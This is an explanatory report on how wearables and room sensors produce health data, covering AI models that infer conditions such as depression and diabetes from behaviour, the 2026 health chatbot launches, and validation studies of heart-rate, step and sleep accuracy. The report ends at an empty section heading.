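# Wearables and room sensors as sources of health data: accuracy, consent, disability bias and over-reading

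## What wearables and room sensors record, and how it becomes health data

Wearables are sensing devices that people carry on the body, such as watches, rings and patches. Phones count as wearables here because they hold many of the same sensors. Ambient sensors, such as cameras, wall-mounted radar units and pads under mattresses, stay in a room or building. Both kinds record how people move, sleep and spend their days, and companies, hospitals and researchers use AI to turn the recordings into statements about health. *Human-centred artificial intelligence for mobile health sensing* (Dang, Spathis and colleagues, 2023) puts the average person's visits to a doctor at about five a year. A watch can record most of the other 360 days, about which the doctor would otherwise learn little.

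Nearly all of this is passive sensing, meaning that the recording goes on without the person doing or reporting anything. A book chapter by Google researchers, *Using Machine Learning to Forecast and Improve Clinical Outcomes and Healthy Aging*, contrasts it with active tests, such as a six-minute walk that someone starts and stops on a phone. Active tests give tidier data, and a model can learn from less of it. Passive sensing asks nothing of the person, which the chapter counts as an advantage for older people who find devices hard to use or don't want to bother with them. The price is that nobody notes down what was going on at the time. (Ambient sensing is also a different thing from the "ambient" AI software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes.)

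### What the sensors physically detect

Each sensor in a watch responds to a physical quantity, and software infers sleep, stress and even steps from the readings.

An accelerometer contains a microscopic weight on springs, etched into a chip. When the chip speeds up, slows down or tilts, the weight shifts, and the chip measures the acceleration in three directions. An optical pulse sensor shines light, usually green, into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the reflection dims slightly with each heartbeat as a little more blood enters the small vessels. A phone calculates its location from the timing of satellite signals, with help from nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, but less accurately indoors. A microphone picks up changes in air pressure, so it records speech, coughing, breathing and the television together. Dang and colleagues describe a test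 of smartwatch recordings from daily life in which people could pick out speech and coughs by listening, but software had more trouble because of the amount and variety of background noise.

The term "infrared camera" covers two kinds of room sensor. One lights the room with infrared lamps that people cannot see and films the reflection, which gives a grey picture in complete darkness. The other, a thermal camera, records the heat that bodies and objects give off, so it needs no lamp. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The delay shows how far away a person is, and small changes in the echo show movements as slight as the rise and fall of a chest. The simplest sensor is the motion detector used in burglar alarms, which reacts when a warm body crosses its field of view. Its output is little more than a list of times and doesn't show who moved. A mattress pad measures pressure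 or vibration, and a sensitive one can detect breathing and the tiny recoil of the body at each heartbeat.

The Google chapter groups wearable and ambient sensors together because their data can look much alike by the time they reach a model. They differ quite a lot for the people being recorded, who can take off a watch that tracks only its wearer, wherever they go, while a wall sensor stays on and records anyone who enters the room, including visitors and the night nurse.

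### A week with half the steps

Dang and colleagues divide the engineering into pre-processing, feature extraction and modelling, which covers the software. Five stages help to trace the data back into a person's life: the raw signal, the derived measure, the behaviour label, the health inference, and the advice or entry in a record. For example, a woman whose watch usually shows about 8,000 steps a day might average 4,000 this week.

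Her accelerometer takes fifty readings a second in each of three directions, producing some 13 million numbers a day, or about 90 million over the week. Even the raw signal misses some of her movement. Her wrist barely swings while she pushes a pram, so the watch picks up little of that walking, and it picks up none of her movement when she leaves it on the bedside table.

A derived measure is a number that software computes from the raw signal, in this case the step count. The program filters out noise, detects the regular rise and fall of walking, and counts the steps. This reduces ninety million numbers to seven daily totals that she can read and compare. The totals don't show how she walked. She may have limped, or stopped every fifty metres to catch her breath, which might matter far more to a doctor than the total. The count also depends on the manufacturer's own rules. The Google chapter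 warns that this processing is specific to each maker, and that devices of the same type from different makers are not equally accurate. If her phone counted the same walks as her watch, another program has to choose between the two counts. Google describes its Health app as "addressing overlaps and filling the gaps", which is useful, but it means that the total on the screen depends partly on how the app combines the data.

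The software then gives her week a behaviour label, such as "less active than usual", or "mostly at home" if it also uses her phone's location. To do this, it divides the continuous data into meaningful pieces, such as separate trips within a long location trace. The label usually leaves out the uncertainty in the data. If she had walked her normal 8,000 steps a day all week but left the watch on its charger for half of it, her average would also be 4,000. A well-designed app marks those hours as missing because the optical sensor finds no pulse, while a poorly designed one counts them as sitting.

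A health inference is a conclusion about her condition, state or risk. It requires comparing her data with either her personal baseline, meaning her own usual range, or a population norm, the usual range in some comparison group. The choice matters because 4,000 steps is a steep drop for her but an ordinary day for many other people. The inference also requires medical knowledge from outside her watch, either from a rule or from a model trained on other patients. The Google chapter mentions falling activity as a possible sign of worsening heart failure, and as an input to a second model that predicts hospital admission. Dang and colleagues list fitness, obesity and mortality among the things researchers try to infer from movement data, and depression and dementia for location data. Her drop in steps is therefore a reasonable clue, but a cold, a sprained ankle, a deadline or a week at the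 beach could also explain it. These other explanations tend to be lost when the data is turned into a health inference.

The last step is advice to the user or an entry in her record. In OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a sample screen shows the chatbot using activity data from someone who has missed a workout to suggest 25 minutes of brisk walking after dinner. That is good advice if the user has just been busy, but not if they have a stress fracture. A record entry lasts, and someone who reads "activity down by half" next year will not see the signal behind it or know about the charger. Even correct data may not help the person. The Google chapter cites a weight-loss trial in which people who used wearable technology lost less weight than people on a conventional programme, and the investigators could not say why.

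### Two meanings of "context"

People who build and sell these systems talk a lot about context, and they use the word for two different things.

The first is contextual data, which describes behaviour and surroundings and helps someone interpret another health measurement. Suppose a nurse finds that the woman's blood pressure is high. If her watch shows five short nights and hardly any exercise, the nurse may want to repeat the reading after a more normal week before anyone suggests tablets. This is what the companies mostly mean when they promise to put a lab result or a doctor's note "in context".

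The second meaning covers the circumstances that explain the sensor data itself, such as the illness, the holiday or the charger. In an example from the Google chapter, a man's heart rate slows over some months. He may have become fitter through exercise, or he may have a new job with health insurance that lets him afford a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, to prevent his migraines. According to the chapter, a model may produce misleading predictions unless somebody also records the job and the prescription.

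The first kind of context depends on the second. If the watch was in a drawer for two of those five short nights, the nurse can learn nothing about blood pressure from those two. Extra sensors help up to a point, since a missing pulse can show that the watch was on its charger and a location trace can show that the wearer was at the beach. A medical record may show that the person takes a beta-blocker, if it is up to date. But sensors register a deadline or a bereavement only as less walking and worse sleep. The obvious way to find out the cause is to ask the person, and passive sensing leaves out that step.

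### Where the sensors are, and how many people use them

Consumer use is by far the largest setting for wearables, at least in the United States, which has good surveys. *National trends in the use of wearables for health management* (Pedroso and Khera, 2026) used a national health survey to estimate that 30.2% of adults used a wearable in 2020 and 41.1%, or 108 million people, in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) reports that 37% of adults had a smartwatch in February 2026, but only 24% of those aged 65 and over, who have more illness to detect. TechTarget reports that 46% of the 8,000 adults surveyed by the venture firm Rock Health in December 2025 said they owned a wearable.

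These numbers are fairly close, but estimates of how often people wear their devices vary widely. Pedroso and Khera put daily use at 18.5% in 2024, while 83% of the owners in Rock Health's survey said they wore their device at least five days a week. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, because Pedroso and Khera looked at wearables for managing health, and "every day" is a stricter test than five days in seven. Either way, gaps in the record are normal, and software designed for a complete week of data will often not get one.

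Families and care services install motion detectors, door sensors and mattress pads in older people's homes, hoping to catch a fall or a slow decline early enough for the person to keep living there. A hallway detector can show that someone has stopped going to the kitchen in the morning, but not why. On days with visitors, it may not even show whether the person went. According to the Google chapter, older people may worry that they lack the skill to operate the equipment, that odd readings will make them anxious, and that the technology will replace in-person care.

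In hospitals, staff already measure patients, and room sensors cover the time between their visits. For instance, a sensor can raise an alarm when a patient at risk of falling starts to climb out of bed, so a nurse can walk in and check. Some psychiatric wards in England use Oxevision, a camera system that estimates pulse and breathing in the bedrooms of patients, some of whom are not free to leave.

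### How the data reaches doctors and chatbots

Doctors see a lot of wearable data, mostly because patients bring it to them. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians in the US, Canada and four European countries early in the year. In the US, 86% said they looked at patients' wearable data at least sometimes, and 67% looked at activity data. But no more than 6% in any country had built it into their clinical workflow. In the surveys that Pedroso and Khera analysed, between 73% and 81% of people were willing to share their data with a clinician, but 19.2% had done so in 2024.

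The AMA calls the barriers "structural, not motivational". Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Healthcare Brew that he would not use data that failed to reach the electronic record where he needed it. Access is surely part of the problem, but the AMA also counts doubts about accuracy among its structural barriers. Physicians who had adopted wearable data trusted it more and worried less about false alarms than those who had not, and easier access would not resolve those concerns.

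Wearable data now also goes to health assistants, which are chatbots or coaches that answer questions using a person's connected health and wearable data. In 2026 all the big AI companies seemed to launch one. OpenAI was first, announcing its assistant on January 7 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), with a waitlist and connections to Apple Health, several wellness apps and US medical records. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the records came through a company called b.well, and notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps. Anthropic presented Claude for Healthcare the same month. In March Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health, which it said will find a "coherent story" in a user's data (The Next Web, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*, 2026). Copilot Health can combine sleep and activity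 data from an Oura ring or a Fitbit with records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers (Nolan, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*, 2026).

Google owns Fitbit, whose health coach runs on Google's Gemini model. In March, Thng (2026) announced in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* that medical records would be added to the coach. In May, Google renamed the Fitbit app Google Health. TechRepublic's *Google Rebrands Fitbit App as ‘Google Health’ in Major AI Wellness Push* (2026) describes the change as a move to put activity, sleep, nutrition and clinical records on one dashboard.

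On July 23 OpenAI began opening its service to all adult users in the US. In January it had promised that health information would never flow back into a user's other chats, but early testers held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the special health area. So the July version can draw on connected data in any conversation, asking permission each time unless the user chooses to always allow it. Wearable data arrives through Apple Health, and OpenAI says that some makers' proprietary scores may not transfer. The chatbot therefore gets mostly derived measures, such as step totals and hours of sleep, rather than the raw signal. It has to carry out the later stages itself, using whatever the user tells it about the circumstances.

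It is hard to say how many people do this. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, but they can do so without connecting a watch. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June that 34% of US adults used chatbots for health. Of those users, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not very or not at all comfortable.

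## What AI models infer about health from everyday behaviour

To train a model to infer health conditions, developers gather sensor records from thousands of people and label each record, for example "has diabetes" or "is pregnant". They adjust the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, then test it on people who were not in the training data. The model learns which behaviours are statistically linked to a label, whether or not the condition causes them. If the people with diabetes in the training data walk less and are also older, a model can score well by detecting signs of age.

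Millions of people produce step counts every hour, but few also supply a label for that data, such as a blood test result or a completed questionnaire from the same week. So developers now often train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns regularities in a large amount of unlabelled data. Developers can then train a simple predictor on top of it with a much smaller labelled set. If the pretrained model is reused for many tasks, researchers call it a foundation model.

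### Apple's behavioural model, step by step

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes WBM, a foundation model that Apple trained on behavioural data from 161,855 US adults who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch and had volunteered for a heart study. Together they contributed about 15 million weeks, or 2.5 billion hours, of data.

WBM's inputs are 27 derived measures rather than raw signals. They include steps, flights of stairs, calories burned, resting heart rate, overnight breathing rate, walking speed, body weight and estimated fitness. The researchers totalled or averaged each measure for every hour, so one person's week became a table with 168 rows and 27 columns.

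Much of that table is empty. Phones recorded steps in 98% of the weeks, but estimated fitness appears in 16% and wrist temperature in 3%. The team filled every gap with the average across all participants and added 27 columns to mark which values were measured. Using each person's own average gave worse results in early experiments, perhaps because some people had too few readings for a reliable average. The extra columns also let the model learn from the gaps, which can be informative because people don't take off their watches at random.

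In pretraining, the software takes two weeks of data from the same person, drops about a quarter of the hours, and compresses each week into a list of 256 numbers called an embedding. It then adjusts the model so that embeddings from the same person are similar and those from different people are different. This stage uses no medical information. The embeddings should reflect traits that persist from week to week, such as age, build or a long-term illness, more than a cold that lasts five days.

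The team deliberately used a simple classifier. For each of 57 health-related tasks, it multiplies the numbers in the embedding by a set of weights and adds up the results. The team fitted the weights on 80% of the participants and tested the predictions on the other 20%.

### What the scores mean

The usual score for a classifier like this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a model gives scores of 80 and 40 to two people with heart failure, and 60, 30 and 10 to three people without. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only the 40 against the 60, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

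AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people who have a condition above people who don't. It doesn't show what share of the people who receive an alert are ill, which also depends on how common the condition is.

Erturk and colleagues compared WBM with two alternatives. One was a simple baseline: the average and spread of the same 27 measures, plus the person's age, sex and body mass index. The other was an earlier Apple foundation model that works from the raw signal of the optical pulse sensor. These are some of the AUROC results:

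| Target | Simple baseline | Behaviour (WBM) | Raw pulse signal | WBM and pulse together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes, by blood test | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Depression, ever diagnosed | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Taking a beta-blocker | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.844 |

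Behavioural data predicts infections and injuries slightly better than the pulse signal does, because they change how much people move. The pulse signal is much better for diabetes. Behavioural data also does better for beta-blockers, even though they act on the heart, because the hourly averages show a slower heart rate all day, while the watch records the raw pulse signal only a few times a day. On 47 survey questions about illnesses and medicines, the pulse model beat the behaviour model (WBM) on 29, and combining the two gave the best results on 42. WBM beat the simple baseline on 39, but the typical gain was only 0.017, so averages plus age, sex and body mass index already provide most of the predictive accuracy for long-standing conditions.

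WBM's largest lead over the pulse model was for weekly sleep duration, where it accounted for 59% of the variation, against 11% for the pulse model. For deep sleep, the pulse model did better, 33% to 27%. The sleep labels were the watch's own estimates, which another Apple algorithm computes from accelerometer data. WBM had no sleep data among its inputs, so it inferred roughly what that algorithm would produce from hourly steps and heart rate. Nobody compared the results with sleep laboratory measurements, and any error in the watch's estimate counts as correct in this test.

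### Present states, existing diagnoses and future events

"Predicting diabetes" can mean detecting a person's current state, inferring a diagnosis they already have, or forecasting an illness that has not begun. Reports use "predict" for all three, although they differ a lot in difficulty and usefulness.

WBM's 47 survey tasks cover what people already knew when they joined the study, such as whether they had ever received a particular diagnosis or currently took a type of medicine. In the test group, 39% reported a diagnosis of depression, and someone who recovered ten years ago counts the same as someone who is ill today. The model can also infer a condition from the effects of treatment, such as a heart rate slowed by a drug, in which case a doctor has already identified the condition.

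The tasks on infection, injury and pregnancy concern states that change over time, so the results depend on which weeks count as positive. For infections, the positive period runs from one week before the reported illness to four weeks after it, so a model can score well mostly by recognising people who are already ill or recovering. For pregnancy, it covers the nine months before delivery and the month after. The tests show that behavioural data contain signs of these conditions, but not that a watch could give early warning. Erturk and colleagues write that they did not design WBM to forecast.

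### Adding a Fitbit to the medical record

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Clinic*, came closer to forecasting health conditions. They tested whether Fitbit data improved predictions of ten conditions, using records from All of Us, a US research programme whose volunteers share medical records and, in some cases, Fitbit data. A person counted as a new case only if the first evidence of the condition, such as a diagnosis code or a prescription, appeared at least 180 days after Fitbit tracking began. These rules and data-quality checks excluded most people. For depression, 2,430 of the 8,477 participants with linked data remained, and the final test used 487 people, of whom about 72 were new cases.

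The researchers reduced 180 days of Fitbit data to 221 numbers, such as the average, minimum, maximum and trend of daily steps, resting heart rate and minutes of deep sleep. They represented the medical record in two ways, as a checklist of the codes it contained and as an embedding from CEHR-GPT, a model pretrained on patients' timelines. A standard statistical classifier then used the record alone, the Fitbit data alone, or both.

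Adding Fitbit data raised AUROC for all ten conditions, by an average of 0.089. The score for type 2 diabetes rose from 0.751 to 0.873, but the score for heart failure rose only from 0.862 to 0.881. Wang and colleagues suggest that the record alone left less room for improvement for heart failure, and that an acute condition may leave fewer signs in daily data. A record may well contain many warning signs before heart failure, since patients tend to see doctors about breathlessness or swollen legs.

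The choice of prediction point weakens the claim to forecast disease. For each new case, it was one day before the first evidence of the disease. Many of these people must have had symptoms by then, and some presumably had an appointment. For everyone else, the prediction point was one day before their last medical record, which may have been years later. The two groups' Fitbit data could therefore come from different periods, and changes in devices or habits over those years, such as those during the pandemic, might help a model tell the groups apart.

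For eight of the ten conditions, the model using only Fitbit summaries scored higher than the better of the two models using only medical records. For high cholesterol, it scored 0.804, and adding the medical record raised that to 0.808. High cholesterol has no obvious effect on how someone walks or sleeps, but it is associated with age, weight and fitness. The published tables include no model using only age and sex, so it is unclear how much of the score those two factors explain.

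Wang and colleagues also compared their 221 summaries with embeddings from MOMENT, a large foundation model pretrained on time series from many fields. The summaries are averages and trends that a spreadsheet could calculate, yet they scored 4.4 points higher on average when each method used only Fitbit data, and the gap was much larger for depression (0.797 against 0.671). The paper reports that the summaries did better for all ten conditions, but its own table shows MOMENT slightly ahead for high blood pressure and acid reflux.

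A model pretrained on step counts does somewhat better. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained StepFM on 141 million minutes of step counts alone, from participants in a US national health survey who wore a motion sensor on the wrist. It learned to predict the next hour's steps from the hours before, much as a language model predicts the next word. StepFM's average AUROC across 21 conditions was 0.732, compared with 0.707 for a simple classifier using 99 hand-made features, such as daily totals and the regularity of a person's routine. Longer recordings helped about as much as switching from the classifier to StepFM, which scored 0.693 with one day of data and 0.732 with seven.

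The methods in that comparison tended to do well and badly on the same conditions. StepFM's scores were high for diabetes (0.851), heart failure (0.832) and stroke (0.828), and low for depression (0.664) and chronic bronchitis (0.649). Wu and colleagues conclude that how strongly a condition is linked to physical activity limits prediction more than the choice of model does. Age could produce a similar pattern, because diabetes, heart failure and stroke become more common as people get older.

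### Age, sex and contact with care

WBM estimated users' age from their behaviour to within 3.7 years on average and distinguished men from women almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. These results are partly circular, because some of the model's 27 inputs come from formulas that already include the user's age and sex. But the pulse model, which doesn't use those inputs, did about as well.

Testing a health prediction among people of similar age can show how much it depends on age. For heart failure, Apple's simple baseline scored 0.824 across all adults but only 0.56 to 0.59 within each of three age bands, a little better than guessing. Most of its overall accuracy came from ranking older people above younger ones. WBM's score fell less, from 0.858 overall to 0.815 among people over 47 and 0.763 in the middle band. It scored 0.618 among those aged 33 and under, although that band had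 only about 30 cases. Erturk and colleagues think the drop probably means that WBM was also using demographic information.

A model that infers age from watch data can still be useful, since age is a genuine risk factor, but a doctor can get the patient's age without a watch. The watch data should therefore be judged by how much they improve a model that already includes age. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from Google, where a team of AI agents proposed, tested and criticised possible markers of disease. The agents found that people whose sleep duration varied more from night to night tended to have worse depression scores. When the researchers added the best wearable features to a model based on demographics, it explained four percentage points more of the variation in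 depression and two points more of the variation in insulin resistance. These gains were real but small, and the twelve clinicians who reviewed the findings rated them higher for validity than for added clinical value or for how confident they would be in acting on them.

Differences in who sees a doctor can similarly distort a model's results. When training labels come from doctors' diagnoses, a person with undiagnosed depression is labelled healthy. The problem is worse when researchers recruit ill people from a clinic and healthy people from somewhere else, because the model can treat any difference between the two places as a symptom.

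In *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026) combined Garmin watch data from outpatients at a German clinic with data from Dutch students, 282 people in all, and tried to identify those who scored above a standard cut-off on a depression questionnaire. A model using the watch data reached an AUROC of 0.82. A model given only whether each person came from the clinic or the student study reached 0.78. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.85, so the watch data did add something. When the researchers controlled for age, the AUROC of the watch-only model fell to 0.71.

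The sleep data suggests how this can happen. People above the cut-off got up at about 7:15 on average, and the others at about 8:30. Early waking can be a symptom of depression, but lectures that start at ten would also explain the difference. The two groups took nearly the same number of steps a day on average, 6,359 and 6,314.

### Do mood models work on new people?

A model that relies on one group's habits should do worse on another group, and mood research has tested this more thoroughly than most fields. Much of this research uses three datasets from US college students. According to *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), the earliest, StudentLife, followed 48 students for one ten-week term with an app that recorded sleep, activity and other daily behaviour. The College Experience study followed 215 students for four years, including the pandemic. GLOBEM collected phone app and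 Fitbit data from 497 students at one university, for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some of these students took part in more than one year.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, used those four years of data to test how well 18 algorithms could detect whether a student had reported at least mild symptoms on a short questionnaire. The researchers call this "depression detection", but the weekly questions also cover anxiety, and nearly half of the responses counted as positive. They scored the algorithms by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive reports and the share of negative reports that a model classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

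When the algorithms were trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the last 20%, the best scored 0.691. The same algorithm scored 0.502 when it was trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth. The algorithm that transferred best, which the team had designed for that purpose, scored 0.547. The pandemic was partly responsible, since it cut daily steps by nearly half. Another experiment points to a deeper problem, which is that a model tested on students from its own training data might do well by recognising the student and repeating that student's usual mood. With 50 days of data from each person, a simple model could identify which of 705 student-years a new day belonged to 46% of the time.

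Methods have changed in the four years since those results. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe weeks of sensor data in words and then predict the questionnaire score from the description alone. The idea is that a description such as "sleep has become irregular" should keep its meaning from one university to another better than a cut-off in minutes. On datasets left out of training, the model's average error was 3% to 10% lower than that of strong conventional models. It also carried over, without retraining, to a different benchmark with other sensors. The improvement is modest. If a conventional model missed by one point on average, TimeSRL would miss by at least 0.9.

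*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that uses a general-purpose language model to track depression symptoms, without training it on sensor data. Separate copies of the model compare a person's sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use at two times at least 50 days apart. Another copy combines the four comparisons, and a last one estimates how the person would answer the questionnaire at the later time. The system then classifies the symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse. Its balanced accuracy was 0.57 on the GLOBEM dataset and 0.52 on College Experience, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for the best trained models and 0.33 for guessing. For anxiety, it barely outperformed the best trained models.

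These results call for caution because the tests covered only 124 and 40 people, and because the system starts from each person's earlier questionnaire score. That score is informative by itself, since someone who began with no symptoms can only stay the same or get worse. The other models in the comparison were also given the score, except for one that always gave the most common answer. None used the score alone, so it is unclear how much the sensors contributed.

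All of this concerns American students, and results outside that group are mixed. Ji and colleagues cite work by Müller and co-authors in which depression predictions from location data were much worse in a large, varied sample than among students. Meegahapola and co-authors studied mood in 678 participants in eight countries, according to *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025). *PULSE* (2026) summarises that study as showing that models meant for the whole population did poorly across countries, while country-specific models that also adapted to the individual could do much better.

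StepFM's results abroad were mixed. It scored 0.889 for disability among people with multiple sclerosis in Switzerland who wore Fitbits. In a British group, it scored 0.789 for anxiety but 0.478 for cognitive impairment, slightly worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues also fitted a new classifier to labelled data from each group, so only the way of summarising steps carried over. A clinic without labelled data from its own patients could not repeat the exercise. Transfer would be harder still for sensors fixed in a home, because their data depend on the layout of the rooms and the number of residents as well as the person's health.

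In contrast to these results, the meta-analysis *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.96. The gap is probably due to the kind of test. Separating depressed patients from healthy volunteers within one study is much easier than tracking changes in people who all have the diagnosis, which is what a doctor treating depression would need. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* reviewed research on that harder task from 2012 to 2022. Of almost 13,000 articles, nine met its criteria, and one of the nine succeeded in distinguishing states such as worsening and recovery.

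A separate model for each person doesn't have to work on anyone else, but it requires everyone to answer questionnaires for months. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* followed people for a year and tested each model only on days that came after its training data. The sensor data gave a useful improvement over a simple personal baseline for only some participants.

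## How accurately the devices measure

Health predictions from wearables are based on derived measures such as heart rate, steps and hours of sleep, so errors in those measures carry over into the predictions. To find the errors, researchers record a person with the device and a reference standard, the trusted method for that quantity, at the same time. Accuracy is how closely the device agrees with the reference. The reference standard for heart rate is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which detects the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the skin. The reference standard for sleep is polysomnography, usually a night in a laboratory with electrodes on the scalp, around the eyes and on the chin.

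Some smartwatch scores, such as "readiness" and "recovery", have no reference standard, so they can't be checked against a laboratory test. They combine sleep, heart rate and recent exercise using a formula that differs from maker to maker. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 14 such scores from 10 manufacturers, which found that the formulas generally lacked published validation.

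### Right on average, wrong for the person

Suppose four people pedal on exercise bikes until an ECG shows 100 beats a minute for each of them. Their watches show 80, 90, 110 and 120.

The bias is the average difference between device and reference, keeping the plus and minus signs. Here the differences are −20, −10, +10 and +20, so the bias is zero. The mean absolute percentage error ignores the signs and averages the errors as percentages of the reference values, which gives 15%. The limits of agreement estimate the range that contains about 95% of individual differences, provided the errors roughly follow a bell curve. They equal the bias plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences, which is about 18 here, so the limits run from 36 beats too low to 36 too high.

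This watch's average error is zero, but when it shows a heart rate of 110 beats per minute, the true rate could be anywhere from 74 to 146. Errors like these cancel out over thousands of people, so a device can be good enough for a large research trial and still mislead a doctor about one patient.

Many published studies don't allow a proper check of a device's accuracy. *Keeping Pace with Wearables* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 systematic reviews containing 249 validation studies of consumer wearables. Only 166 of the studies used an accepted reference standard, and only 75 of those 166 used suitable statistics. The paper estimates that about 11% of the 310 consumer wearables released by then had been validated for even one measure.

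### Heart rate, calories and steps

Heart rate is among the better measures, with a typical error of about 3% either way according to one of the reviews that Doherty and colleagues gathered. But the error depends a lot on the moment. Yun, Ko and Lee (2026), in *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, asked 70 healthy men aged 20 to 39 to lift weights while wearing four watches each. An ECG supplied the true heart rate. For calories, the researchers used indirect calorimetry, which calculates energy use from the oxygen a person consumes and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. These were the average errors:

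| Watch | Heart rate over the session (beats/min) | Heart rate just after a set | Heart rate one minute later | Calories for the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | −0.4 | −4.3 | +1.5 | +156 |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | −4.4 | −25.6 | +0.5 | +112 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | −3.4 | −19.6 | +0.3 | +7 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 5 | −2.4 | −11.8 | −0.1 | +160 |

Just after a set, the ECG showed an average of 147 beats a minute and the Samsung watch showed 121. Gripping a bar tenses the forearm and changes how the watch presses on the skin, which may disturb the optical signal. The researchers read the numbers off the screens, so they couldn't tell whether the sensor had lost the pulse or the display lagged. The cause makes no difference to someone who checks their pulse between sets, but it matters a great deal if a model uses heart rate during hard effort.

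The Fitbit's calorie count was less accurate than it looks in the table. Its limits of agreement ran from 123 calories too low to 138 too high, in a workout that used about 140. The men all did much the same exercise, so their true totals varied little. Guessing 140 for every man would have missed by about 11 calories on average, while the Fitbit missed by 57 and the other watches by more than 100. Weightlifting is hard for a watch to measure because the wrist can be nearly still while the legs work. Lepley and colleagues report that calorie errors for wearables in general often exceed 10% to 20%.

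Step counts are more accurate. One review summarised by Doherty and colleagues found that wrist devices undercounted by 9% on average, but the median was only 2%, so a few poor results skewed the average. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* reports errors from under 2% to over 26% in studies from 2015 to 2017, with most devices undercounting, especially at low speeds or outdoors. Wrist devices detect the rhythm of the arm, which is weaker in people who shuffle. Among people who walk, counts may therefore be least accurate for those whose steps doctors most want to know about. They can be even less accurate for wheelchair users.

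In a laboratory, an observer can count steps from a video, but this is impractical for a week of ordinary life, so researchers often use another motion sensor as the reference. For example, Spartano, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the Apple Watch with the Actical, another activity monitor, in *Agreement Between Apple Watch and Actical Step Counts in a Community Setting*. Agreement between two motion sensors is some evidence that they are accurate, but both may miss the same slow steps.

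### Sleep stages

Watches and rings estimate sleep from stillness and changes in the pulse, not from brain activity, so they tend to record a person who lies awake without moving as asleep.

Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, compared the devices with polysomnography over one night in 62 adults, some with suspected sleep apnoea. Every device correctly identified more than 90% of the 30-second periods in which people were asleep, but only 29% to 52% of those in which they were awake. The Garmin recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, compared with 42 minutes in the laboratory recordings. It therefore missed most of the time awake, which is what people with insomnia complain about.

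High overall agreement can hide errors in detecting wakefulness. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) found that an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch each agreed with the laboratory on sleep or wakefulness at least 91% of the time. But the 35 participants had no sleep disorders and slept for about 90% of their time in bed, so a device that labelled the whole night as sleep would have scored almost as well.

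For this reason, researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for distinguishing wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep and dreaming (REM) sleep was 0.55 to 0.65 in the healthy group, but only 0.21 to 0.53 in the mixed group that Schyvens and colleagues studied. The laboratory standard is also imperfect, since two trained people scoring the same recording agree about 80% of the time.

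The Oura ring measured deep sleep accurately on average but not for individuals. The ring and the laboratory both found an average of 95 minutes, but they agreed poorly on which participants had more or less. Robbins and colleagues measured this agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.4 counts as poor. The ring scored 0.32, while the Apple Watch scored 0.13 and also underestimated deep sleep by 43 minutes. Apple's behavioural model WBM learned to predict sleep labels that came from the watch itself, so the deep-sleep labels probably contained similar errors.

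Schyvens and colleagues suggest that the better devices could still track large, lasting changes in someone's sleep. That may be true, but they couldn't test it because they recorded each person for only one night. They also lost some or all of the data from 18 of 43 Garmin recordings and 15 of 35 Apple Watch recordings, even though staff had charged and synced every device.

### Heart-rate variability

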